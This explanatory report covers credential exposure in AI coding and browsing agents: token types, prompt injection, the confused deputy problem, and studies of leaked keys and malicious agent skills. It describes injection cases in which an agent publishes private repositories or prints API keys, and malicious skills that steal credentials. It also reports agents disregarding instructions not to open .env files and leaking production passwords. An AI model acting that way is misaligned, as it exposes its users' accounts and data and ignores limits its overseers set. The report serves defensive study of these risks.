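# Credential exposure in AI coding and browsing agents

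## Tokens, agents and the ways a token is exposed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents edit files, run commands and upload the results to hosting sites such as GitHub. Browsing agents open web pages, click and fill in forms. Much of this work requires access to somebody's account, so the agent needs a token, which is a string or cookie that a service accepts as proof of a login or a permission. Credential exposure is the leak of a token, or its use for something the owner did not want.

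Agents now use the same tokens as people and conventional programs, for whom most tokens were designed. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials a coding agent tends to inherit from the developer whose computer it runs on: an SSH key (a private key for logging in to other machines), a GitHub token, a saved profile for a cloud provider, and a token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. These credentials happen to be on the machine, and the developer set up none of them for the agent's task.

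### What a service issues after a login

A user signs in with a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from a phone. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that people who are constantly asked for these again find workarounds that defeat the purpose of the prompts. *Session Management*, a chapter of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, therefore prefers a session, in which the user signs in once. The service generates a random secret in direct response to the login, records which user it belongs to, and sends it to the user's browser. From then on, the browser presents the secret and the service accepts it as evidence of the login. NIST requires the secret to have at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values, so an attacker has little hope of guessing one and has to steal it.

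On the web this secret is usually a session cookie, a token that a website stores in the browser to keep a user signed in. *Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), a draft of the internet standard, describes how the server sends a short string in a response header, and the browser stores it and attaches it to later requests to the same site. The server looks up the string in its own records to find the session, so the string need not contain anything about the user.

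Replaying a stolen session cookie avoids the password and the second factor because the server checked those when it created the session and checks only the cookie on later requests. An attacker who imports the cookie into another browser therefore appears to the server as the same user. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, reports that the hacking group APT29 used stolen cookies to reach cloud resources during the SolarWinds compromise, and that another group, Star Blizzard, got into email accounts that had multi-factor login switched on. Encrypting the cookie's contents does not prevent this, as van Kesteren and Hofmann point out, because the attacker can send the cookie back without reading it.

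The end of the session does limit the attacker. NIST requires one time limit on the whole session and another on inactivity, and the user must sign in again when either runs out. But activity resets the inactivity timer, and a service that cannot distinguish the attacker from the user will presumably count the attacker's requests as activity, so only the overall limit would stop an attacker who stays active.

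A cookie that works this way is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, from any machine. The term comes from OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) illustrates the standard with a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. Before OAuth, the user gave the printing service her password. The service had to store the password, could reach everything in her account, and kept that access until she changed the password, which also locked out every other program using it. With OAuth, she signs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and the server issues the printing service an access token with a limited lifetime and scope (the set of actions and resources the token permits).

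The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service sends only to that server, to get a new access token when the old one expires. In the bearer token part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Jones and Hardt (2012) warn that anyone who has a bearer token can use it exactly as its rightful holder can. A key-bound token, by contrast, works only with a private key held by its rightful user.

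Developers also use two simpler kinds of token, which they create by hand and paste into a program's settings. An API key is a secret, usually long-lived, that a program uses to identify itself to a service, for example to call a language model and charge the account. A personal access token replaces a user's password when a program or command acts on that user's behalf. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens over the older "classic" type.

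| Token | Who issues it | How long it lasts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | The website, at login | Until logout or a time limit; van Kesteren and Hofmann call two weeks reasonable | Whatever the user can do on the site |
| OAuth access token | An authorization server, usually after the user approves | Often short; 3,600 seconds in the sample reply of Jones and Hardt | The approved scope, or less |
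| OAuth refresh token | The same server, together with the access token | Possibly long after the user has left the application, according to NIST | Getting new access tokens of equal or narrower scope |
| Personal access token | The service, when the user creates one in the account settings | At GitHub, a period the user picks, or no expiry | Classic: all repositories the user can reach. Fine-grained: chosen repositories and actions |
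| API key | The service, at the account holder's request | Often no fixed end | Depends on the service: one project, or several |

The last two rows matter most for coding agents. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and services. Of these servers, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. So agents most often carry tokens whose limits depend on a choice somebody made, or skipped, when creating them. Under Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*, for instance, users can create keys that never expire unless their organisation has set a maximum lifetime. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* also notes that a program sends its key with its requests, which makes the key more likely to end up in a log.

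### The agent loop and the places a token can sit

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into a model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment that the tools act on. At each step, the software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: instructions, files, web pages and earlier tool results. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, a structured request to read a file, run a command or open a page. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the task is done.

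When an agent updates a file, the model requests a read, the software fetches the file, and the model generates a new version and requests a write. After the read, the whole file is in the model's context, including any password somebody left in it.

Note that the model never contacts a service directly. The surrounding software does, and it can attach a token that the model has never received. This is why the location of the token makes such a difference. There are five places to consider:

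- The context. A token gets here when a user pastes it or when a tool result contains it. The model can then repeat it in anything it generates, including a command or a public comment.
- The process environment, a list of named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often put API keys here. A command that the agent runs normally receives a copy of the list.
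- A file, such as a project's settings or the SSH key in the user's home directory. Software running under the same user account can usually read it.
- The browser's cookie store. The browser attaches session cookies to requests without any action by the model, so a browsing agent can use a login whose cookie never appears in its context. The cookies are still on the machine, though. MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* lists the disk and the browser's memory among the places where attackers find them.
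- A vault, which is a store that holds credentials outside the agent's environment. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, adds the credential to the request on its way out. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one such arrangement.

A token moves easily between the first three. An agent that opens a settings file to find out why a program fails copies any token in that file into its context. Printing the process environment, a routine debugging step, does the same with any token stored there.

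### Disclosure and misuse in place

A token can cause harm in two ways, which call for different defences. The first is disclosure, in which someone who should not have the token's value obtains it, often through exfiltration (sending the data out to them). If it is a bearer token, that person can use it from another machine, without the agent.

Misuse in place means that the token stays where it is and someone steers the agent into using it. In one such incident that Ganesan collects, an attacker posted a malicious issue (a public bug report) in a GitHub repository. An agent read it, then read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The attacker never needed to obtain the token that gave the agent access to those repositories.

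Giving a token a short lifetime or binding it to a key makes a stolen copy less useful. Neither measure does much to prevent misuse in place, because the request comes from the right machine, with the right key, while the token is still valid. Replacing the token afterwards doesn't help much either, since an attacker can steer the agent into misusing the new one. A narrow scope limits the damage whether the token is stolen or misused in place. If the token in the GitHub incident had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones.

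### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Attackers can steer an agent because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker can add to the user's input, and indirect when the text is in something the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an issue. Kim and colleagues describe the indirect case as highly realistic, even though the attacker has the least access. The attacker only needs to be able to write something that the agent will later retrieve. Kim and colleagues consider browsing agents particularly susceptible because these agents process whatever the web contains. Kenney and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no published defence that fully prevents prompt injection.

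A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else, a problem older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX and given it a licence to write to files there so that it could keep statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

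Hardy looked for the faulty code and did not find any. Writing output to the file that the user named had been correct behaviour until the staff added the licence. It was also unclear what the compiler should check. Users had good reasons to name files in other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one in SYSX, and a list of forbidden names would need changing with every new file. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write.

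This is possible because of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program has this permission because of where it runs, not because anyone granted it for the task. The paper compares ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone it recognises. Nobody there chooses a key, so nobody can bring the wrong one or leave one at home.

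Session cookies fit this description. The web address in a request determines what the request is about, and the cookie, which the browser adds automatically, authorises it. Van Kesteren and Hofmann explain that a hostile site can exploit this by causing a visitor's browser to send a request to another site, at an address the hostile site chooses. The browser adds the cookie, so the attacker never learns its contents. Website developers have long had to defend against this attack.

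An agent on a developer's machine is in much the same position as the compiler, but an attacker may be able to redirect it with any sentence it reads, not just a file name. The agent can then use every token within its reach. As at Tymshare, the fault may appear only when someone adds a permission. An agent that summarises web pages can do little damage until its user signs it in to a mailbox.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and permits the program to write to it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because the user had no right to write to that file. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a token issued for one task on one repository. It removes the authority that the task does not need, though an attacker can still steer the agent into damaging that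 repository.

### One pasted key, in five stages

Kenney and colleagues break credential exposure into a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work at Corvic AI, which makes a vault, so they have a commercial interest in recommending one, but the five-stage breakdown is valid without the product. The chain could begin when a developer asks an agent in a chat window for a script that emails customers and pastes the mail service's API key into the message.

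That introduces a reusable secret into a place the agent reads, as putting it in a source file or an MCP configuration would. The developer is also trusting another company. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* warns that uploading an Anthropic API key to a third-party tool gives the tool's developer access to the account.

The key spreads within minutes. The message becomes part of the context, and the chat service saves it in the conversation history. The agent writes the key into the script. A test run fails, and the error message, which includes the request and the key, goes into a log. If the agent has a long-term memory, a copy may end up there too. These systems are built to keep text and make it easy to find, and deleting the original message clears only one of them. The history is also only as secure as the chat account. MITRE's *Web Session Cookie* describes attackers using stolen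 cookies to enter AI applications as another user, which would presumably let them search old conversations for keys.

Nobody has misused the key yet. The trigger is whatever causes the agent to disclose the key or use it wrongly. For example, a week later the agent might read a support ticket in which an attacker has hidden instructions to include the script in the reply. Kenney and colleagues also count ordinary model error as a trigger. The agent might upload the script to a public repository with the key still inside, in which case no attacker is involved until someone finds the key.

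At the execution stage, the mail service receives a request with a valid key and carries it out if the key permits it. The damage depends on the permissions the developer gave the key well before the attack. If the key can only send mail, the attacker can send mail in the company's name and at its expense. If it also gives access to the customer list, the attacker can copy the list.

A leaked API key is worse than a single bad request because it is a long-lived bearer token, which an attacker can keep using from their own machine after the developer has closed the chat and deleted the agent. The key works until it expires or the mail service revokes it, and somebody has to notice the leak before it can be revoked. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2019 study of public GitHub repositories in which many secrets were still valid long after developers had uploaded them.

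A vault acts on the first two stages. If the key never enters the context or the agent's environment, most copies of it are never made. Kenney and colleagues say this leaves execution and persistence unsolved, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation its connection allows.

The chain describes disclosure of a token better than misuse of a token that is never disclosed. An attack on a browsing agent that is signed in to webmail can skip the first two stages, since nobody pastes the session cookie anywhere and it never appears in the context. Instructions injected into a web page are enough to trigger the misuse, and the browser attaches the cookie when the agent presses "send". The attacker has no token to replay and must steer the agent again for every further message, but the first message has already been delivered.

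## Coding agents that read secrets from project files

Developers keep the keys their programs need in or near the project folder, and an agent working on a program reads that folder. A key can therefore enter the agent's context even if no attacker is involved and nobody pastes it into a chat. Some keys go no further than the context and the company that runs the model, but others become public when the developer publishes the folder.

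### The .env file

Many projects keep their keys in a plain-text file called .env, with one name and value on each line. When the program starts, it copies these values into its process environment. Developers usually tell git, the program that records the versions of a project, to ignore the file. This keeps it from being uploaded to GitHub with the rest of the project, but an agent on the same machine can still read it.

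Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program cannot connect to its database. The agent lists the folder and opens .env, since the database address is probably there. The agent's context now contains the database password and unrelated keys for payments and email. Unless the model runs on the developer's own machine, the software sends all of this to the model's provider.

Sometimes the software around the model loads a .env file without the model requesting it. Goldberg's *From .env to Leakage* describes how Dor Munis got a proxy error while logging in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and noticed that his proxy bill was unusually high. Claude Code had automatically loaded a .env file from one of his project folders and was using the proxy address in it. The problem went away when he moved the file. Loading a file this way puts its keys in the process environment, but not yet in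 the model's context.

Goldberg, who works at Knostic, which sells a product to prevent such leaks, also describes two small incidents in which nobody had steered the agent. In one, the coding agent Cursor tried to upload an unrelated file that contained a customer's API key, and Knostic's product stopped it. In the other, Claude Code wrote the Gemini API key of Knostic's chief executive into a test file and uploaded the file to a branch of his project.

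A key can also leak from the model provider. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test by Dragos, a security company. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and decoy credentials to widely used AI services. Third parties opened the addresses and used the decoy Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos reports evidence of compromised providers, careless data handling, and unauthorised access to prompts by companies that run models through online marketplaces. The risk of letting an agent read a .env file therefore depends partly on who runs the model.

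### A missing configuration file, November 2026

Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported a more serious case for the news site TechRadar on 22 November. An AI coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, then read all of the computer's variables and exposed live passwords. After repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions, the assistant wrote that it had leaked production passwords (those of systems in real use) and HR tokens.

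A model's admission is weak evidence on its own, because a model can generate a convincing account of something that never happened. A log of its commands would be better evidence. But the mechanism is ordinary. Programs often read settings from the process environment when a file doesn't contain them, so a competent developer would look there too, though they would probably look up only one variable.

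Udinmwen writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which also explains the ten sessions. A new session normally starts with an empty context, so a correction from the previous one is lost unless somebody saved it. Replacing the passwords after the first session would not have helped for long, because the next session could have exposed the new ones. A code review rarely needs production passwords. If the assistant had run in an environment without them, the same search would have found nothing of value.

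### Keys in instruction files

When developers want a correction to apply in later sessions, they write it in an instruction file, which the coding agent loads into its context at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and Google's Gemini CLI uses GEMINI.md. A key in such a file is in the context from the first step, whatever the task.

*The New .env*, by the security company Radware, measures how often this happens in public repositories. The researchers collected about 100,000 instruction files of nine types from about 45,000 GitHub repositories. A deliberately loose pattern search flagged possible secrets in 24,441 files. A language model then read each candidate in context and classified it as a usable secret, a weak one (such as a test database password) or a false alarm. The researchers checked 210 of these verdicts by hand. About 88% of the "usable" verdicts were right,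 and none of the 120 "false alarm" verdicts they sampled had missed a real secret. They then reviewed every remaining find by hand, which left about 100 usable secrets and 300 weak ones.

The company's headline rate of 0.7% covers only AGENT.md files and includes the weak secrets. The rate for usable secrets is about 0.17% in AGENT.md files and 0.21% in GEMINI.md files. The nine types did not include CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the file that OpenAI's Codex reads, so the rates for two of the best-known agents could be quite different.

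Radware repeatedly found a troubleshooting note that showed the agent a placeholder, labelled as wrong, next to the author's working key, labelled as right. People seem to have typed most of the keys. Only 10% to 16% of the commits (saved changes) that introduced a key carried a sign of AI authorship, though this method would miss an agent's edit that a developer committed without such a mark. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the text meant for the agent was the only documentation that contained the key. The developers had apparently kept it out of the text meant for people.

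### Approved commands that Claude Code saves

Claude Code asks the user before it runs a new command. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in .claude/settings.local.json, a hidden file in the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern, but often it is the exact command, including any password the command contained.

*37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) recommends loading the key into the process environment first and then running the command without the key in it, so that the saved rule doesn't contain the key. The agent can still print the key from the environment, as the assistant in the TechRadar case did.

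The hidden file can become public when the developer publishes the project folder as an npm package, because npm's default exclusions do not cover Claude Code's directory. For *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, published in spring 2026, the security firm Lakera wrote a program that followed npm's feed of new and updated packages and checked each one for the file. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained it, and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held credentials, including GitHub tokens and npm publishing tokens. Someone who found a publishing token might be able to release a malicious version of the package to its users.

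Apiiro, another security company, searched public GitHub for the same file in the first three days of November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 contained a total of 1,379 secrets. It also searched older versions in git's history, a shared settings file and other places, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Database passwords were the largest group, and one belonged to the owner account of a medical records database. Half of the repositories had exposed their secrets for at least 217 days. The most detailed account is IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

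Claude Code tries to keep the file out of git. When it first writes the file in a repository, it adds the file's name to an ignore list that covers every repository on that computer. But the list belongs to the user, so it isn't copied with the project to another computer, and it has no effect on a file that somebody has already committed.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, pointed to this list in his reply, which Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces. He concluded that people had created the public copies by hand and checked them in. Apiiro's data do not fit this conclusion well, because in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that named Claude as co-author had changed the file. The developers may have asked Claude to commit everything in the folder, but that is a normal way to use a coding agent.

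Cherny also recommended auto mode, now the default, in which classifiers handle routine permission requests. A reader objected that auto mode can save sensitive commands too, and Cherny called this a "good catch", according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). He said Anthropic was considering built-in secret scanning but gave no date. Users had reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed that report in January after 60 days without activity.

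Steve Guiguere of the security company Check Point told TechTalks, for *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries*, that he expects AI tools in general to be "securable, but not necessarily secure by default". A safer default is clearly feasible in this case, since Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to write complete approved commands to a project file by default.

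### Chat histories

Coding agents also save the conversation so that the user can resume it later. Claude Code keeps these transcripts on the user's disk as plain text, and one developer had 1.1 GB of them. A transcript includes the results of tool calls, so if an agent opens a .env file, the transcript will contain a copy of every key in that file. It will also contain any secret that an add-on skill prints while it runs. Deleting the .env file does not remove the copies.

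Malware that searches developers' machines for tokens can read these files, and some developers publish them. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts that people had stored in public repositories.

### What a count of leaked keys can show

The largest counts come from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning and monitors public commits on GitHub. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, which Radware cites, found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits in 2025, or about 15 per thousand commits. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP servers. Agents read these files to find out how to start each server, and many setup guides include a step where the developer pastes the server's key into the file.

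| Study | Where it looked | What it found | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radware | About 100,000 instruction files on GitHub | About 100 usable secrets and 300 weak ones | 60% of those it could test |
| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages, 428 with the settings file | 33 files with credentials | No test reported |
| Apiiro, in IT Post | 104,185 saved-command files on GitHub | 1,122 files with secrets | Not tested; one owner confirmed a live key |
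| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on GitHub | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 verified as valid |

A string that looks like a key may have expired, so the last column matters most. The gap between Radware's 60% and GitGuardian's 9% (2,117 of 24,008) may overstate the real difference, because Radware divided by the number of keys it had a harmless way to test, while GitGuardian's total presumably includes many that nobody could test. A working key may open only an empty trial account, and the counts do not measure whether anyone misused the keys.

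According to GitGuardian's report, about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leak a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits in general. This difference is weak evidence that the agent is to blame. The agent may be careless, but its users may also build more programs that need keys, or have less experience in protecting them.

All four studies count only published secrets. If git ignores a .env file, an agent can read it every day without its secrets being counted. The studies also miss secrets in private repositories and in transcripts that stay on the developer's disk. These figures can't be used to work out how often secrets enter an agent's context, though it must happen far more often than they are published.

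### Ignore files, instructions, deny rules and scanners

The simplest remedy is to add Claude Code's directory to the project's ignore files for git and npm, both of which Lakera recommends. Unlike the list on the user's computer, these files stay with the project when it is copied. They prevent the directory from being published but do not limit what the agent reads.

A developer can also write in the instruction file that the agent must not open .env, but the model may fail to follow this instruction. Developers have reported that Claude Code opened a .env file despite project instructions not to.

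A deny rule is stronger because the software enforces it, blocking any attempt by the model to read a forbidden file. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists four places for Claude Code's settings: a user's file, a project's shared file, a local file, and managed settings that an organisation deploys. A rule in one developer's local file does not protect colleagues, so a company would want to use the managed settings.

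Goldberg recommends deny rules for .env files but warns that they are "not guaranteed" to work. One reason is that an agent also runs the project's own program, which has to open .env to start. If the program fails, its error message may include a password from the file, and a rule against reading the file does not cover that message.

Most scanners look for secrets by matching known key formats. This works poorly for passwords, since a password inside a command can look like any other word. When Apiiro ran two popular scanners on its 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed the same 215 files, about one in five.

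Those scanners check files before or after publication. To keep secrets out of the model's context, a scanner has to run earlier, as a hook. A hook is a small program that the agent's software always starts at a fixed point, such as before it sends a prompt or after a tool returns a result, regardless of what the model generates. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) lists hooks as one way to contain an agent, along with sandboxes and better handling of credentials. Some hooks compare the text with fingerprints of the developer's stored secrets. This catches passwords that have no recognisable format, but not secrets that nobody has registered or that a program has encoded differently.

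A more reliable approach is to give the agent no access to valuable secrets. Anthropic advises users to run scripts and tool calls in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. This protects secrets only if the developer does not copy the production keys into it, and the program then needs separate test keys. Smaller services often do not offer test keys, which is one reason real keys end up in .env files.

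Once a key has been public, its owner has to replace it, because deleting the file leaves the key in git's history and in other people's copies of the repository. Apiiro therefore advises replacing keys first and cleaning up afterwards. Owners may have little time to do this. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. Within five minutes of starting to search GitHub, an attacker's AI agent found a leaked secret, signed in with it and began copying data from the victim's cloud vault.

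## Credential leaks in 17,022 agent skills

A developer who keeps every key out of the project folder can still expose one by installing a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that equips an agent for a particular task, such as filling in PDF forms or managing a calendar. Many skills need a token to work. People share skills through GitHub and community marketplaces, mostly without systematic checks on how the skills handle credentials. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills and concluded that 520, or 3.1%, leaked credentials.

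### What a skill can reach

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, Claude loads only the name and description of each skill at the start of a session. When a request matches a description, Claude reads the rest of the file into its context and follows it. If the instructions call for a script, Claude runs the script, and only the output enters its context, not the code.

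A user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the skill then runs inside the agent's session with the files, network access and credentials that the agent already has. The skill has ambient authority because nobody decides which tokens it may use, so a weather skill can read the same cloud credentials as a skill that manages servers.

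The damage also depends on where the agent runs. Skills on Anthropic's API run in a sandbox with no network access, so a script there can't send a token to an attacker's server. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

### From 17,022 skills to 520

Chen and colleagues drew a random 10% sample of the 170,226 skills listed on the SkillsMP marketplace on 12 February 2026. They used a sample because they wanted to run the suspicious skills in separate sandboxes and could not do that for the whole marketplace.

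| Stage | Skills left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 | Not drawn |
| Keyword search | 8,679 | No credential-related term in the text or code |
| Analysis of text and code | 3,156 | No sign of risky credential handling |
| Sandbox runs | 1,427 | No suspicious behaviour |
| Manual labelling | 520 | Legitimate use of a credential |

The keyword search looked for words such as "token" and for the prefixes of well-known key formats. Such a search can also match harmless text, such as a sentence telling the user to get an API key. The next stage kept a match in the instructions only if the surrounding three sentences also mentioned an action such as sending or logging the credential, or contained wording typical of prompt injection or social engineering. For the scripts, a program analysed the code's structure to check whether a credential went into a function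 that prints text, writes a file or sends data over the network.

The researchers then ran each remaining skill in Claude Code with mock credentials placed where real ones would be, in the process environment, settings files and command arguments. Each mock credential had a unique marker, so they could trace a leak to a skill and a run. Three runs used an ordinary task based on the skill's description. In three more, the material the skill processed contained a hidden instruction, for example to output the API key. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one with a hidden instruction.

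Many skills are meant to send a key to the service that issued it, and the sandbox could not distinguish this from theft. Three of the researchers therefore compared the behavior of each of the 1,427 skills with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills and labelled 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious. Their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

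Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked at most once in three ordinary runs and qualified because of the hostile runs. The skill may not have been at fault in all of these cases. Claude Code can run its own commands, so it could have followed the hidden instruction and printed the key from the environment without using any flaw in the skill. A control run with the same hostile text and no skill would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't describe one.

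Another experiment suggests that the distinction matters. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, exposed an agent to indirect prompt injection while it used 200 skills with suspected code flaws. The attacker's command ran with 48.5% of the skills, but nearly always in the agent's own shell (the program that executes its commands) before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of the skills. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

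### The ten patterns

Chen and colleagues found 1,708 issues in the 520 skills and sorted them into ten patterns, four careless and six malicious.

| Pattern | Group | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Careless | 1,007 | A Google Workspace skill prints the user's OAuth tokens |
| Hardcoded credentials | Careless | 249 | A web-scraping skill has a session cookie written into its code and sends it with every request |
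| Insecure storage | Careless | 110 | A script takes a password as part of a command, where other programs can see it |
| Artifact leakage | Careless | 5 | A packaging skill writes a private key to a temporary folder that other users can read |
| Remote exploitation | Malicious | 176 | A trading skill downloads and runs an attacker's script |
| Defence evasion | Malicious | 116 | The trading skill encodes its download command to get past scanners |
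| Credential compromise | Malicious | 28 | A fake system window asks for the user's password |
| Data exfiltration | Malicious | 12 | Code hidden in a logo image sends the browser's cookies to an attacker |
| Resource hijacking | Malicious | 4 | A skill mines cryptocurrency on the user's computer |
| Persistence | Malicious | 1 | A skill keeps a way back into the computer for the attacker |

The total of 1,708 includes cryptocurrency miners and encoding tricks, so it is not a count of leaked tokens. The number of affected skills is easier to interpret. Of the 437 carelessly written skills, 352 exposed credentials in their output, 107 contained hardcoded credentials, 77 stored them insecurely and 5 left them in stray files. Some had several of these problems. Of the malicious skills, 37.3% combined attack patterns. One was advertised as a system administration tool, but its script stole an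 SSH key, recorded keystrokes, mined cryptocurrency and gave the attacker remote control.

The patterns also differ in whose credentials they expose. A script that prints a token usually exposes the user's, while a hardcoded credential typically belongs to the skill's author, who has made it public. Some authors embed tokens on purpose. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports hardcoded secrets in 32% of confirmed malicious skills, including tokens the attackers needed for their own operation.

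About 72% of the hardcoded cases had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, and Chen and colleagues infer that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials. This is weak evidence without the corresponding figure for skills that have no hardcoded credentials. That figure could also be high, because people who write skills for coding agents probably use coding agents for most of their work.

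### How a printed token enters the context

Information exposure accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills, or 73.5%. The Google Workspace skill shows how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free afternoon next week:

1. The agent reads the skill's instructions and runs its login script.
2. The user approves the login, and Google issues an access token and a refresh token.
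3. The script prints both tokens, perhaps because its author once wanted to check that the login had worked.
4. The software around the model captures everything the script prints and adds it to the context as the result of the tool call.
5. At the next step, the software sends the context, including the tokens, to the company that runs the model.

When the author tested the script in a terminal, the tokens appeared only on the author's own screen. When an agent runs the script, the same line of code sends the tokens to the model. Printing the tokens also wastes an advantage of skills, which is that the model receives only a script's output. A script can log in and fetch a calendar without the model receiving a token, provided that it prints only the calendar.

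At this point no attacker has the tokens. Chen and colleagues note that someone could ask the agent to show them, but the person at the keyboard is normally their owner. An attacker needs another way into the conversation, such as a hidden instruction in a document that the agent reads later in the session. Li and colleagues point out that a later prompt injection can reach anything in the context, whereas reading a secret from a conventional log requires access to the computer's files. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak from the Google Workspace skill with an indirect injection in their sandbox. Losing the refresh token would be worse than losing the access token, because the refresh token may last longer.

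Removing the print statement fixes only one skill, so Chen and colleagues recommend that the agent's software remove recognisable credentials from every skill's output before it enters the context. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) built such a filter, which replaces each secret with a fake value in the same format and restores the real one only on the user's machine. None of the 852 planted credentials leaked, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as without the filter. With ordinary redaction, task success fell to 2.5%. Like other scanners, the filter may still miss an unusual password.

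Some skills expose credentials through their instructions rather than through print statements. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 of the 3,984 skills then on ClawHub, another marketplace, had flaws that expose credentials. An email skill told the agent to give the user an inbox address that contained the API key. A shopping skill told the agent to ask for a card number and security code and put both into a command, so they had to pass through the model. Snyk sells tools for finding such problems, but anyone can check these examples by reading the skills' instructions.

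### Reading the text and the code together

According to Chen and colleagues, 397 of the 520 skills, or 76.3%, leaked credentials through both instructions and code. Another 107 leaked them through code alone and 16 through instructions alone.

One malicious skill offered weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. The description alone is harmless, and the script alone might look like part of a backup tool. A reviewer who reads both can see that a weather forecast does not require the user's credentials. A skill's instructions can also tell the agent to pass the user's key to a script, which seems reasonable unless the reviewer also reads the script and sees that it forwards the key to a server not named in the instructions.

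The high percentage follows partly from the definition of a leak. The researchers counted an exposure only if the skill's stated purpose neither declared nor required it, so they usually had to read that purpose to decide. Only 111 candidates triggered both the text filter and the code filter, so at least 286 of the 397 triggered just one. This conflicts with the researchers' stronger claim that only joint analysis of text and code can detect such cases. A conventional scanner can therefore shortlist many of these skills, but somebody has to compare the text with the code to work out which ones leak.

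### What "exploitable" means

Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable, meaning that a credential escaped through at least one channel while the skill was running. The most common channel was printed output, in 394 skills, while 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker's server. A skill could leak credentials through several channels.

The paper attributes all 466 to normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with the sandbox results. Since 237 skills leaked at most once in three ordinary runs, at most 283 of the 520 leaked repeatedly without an attack. At least 183 of the 466 must therefore have qualified through the hostile runs. For those skills, "exploitable" means that an attacker who can put text where the agent will read it may obtain a credential.

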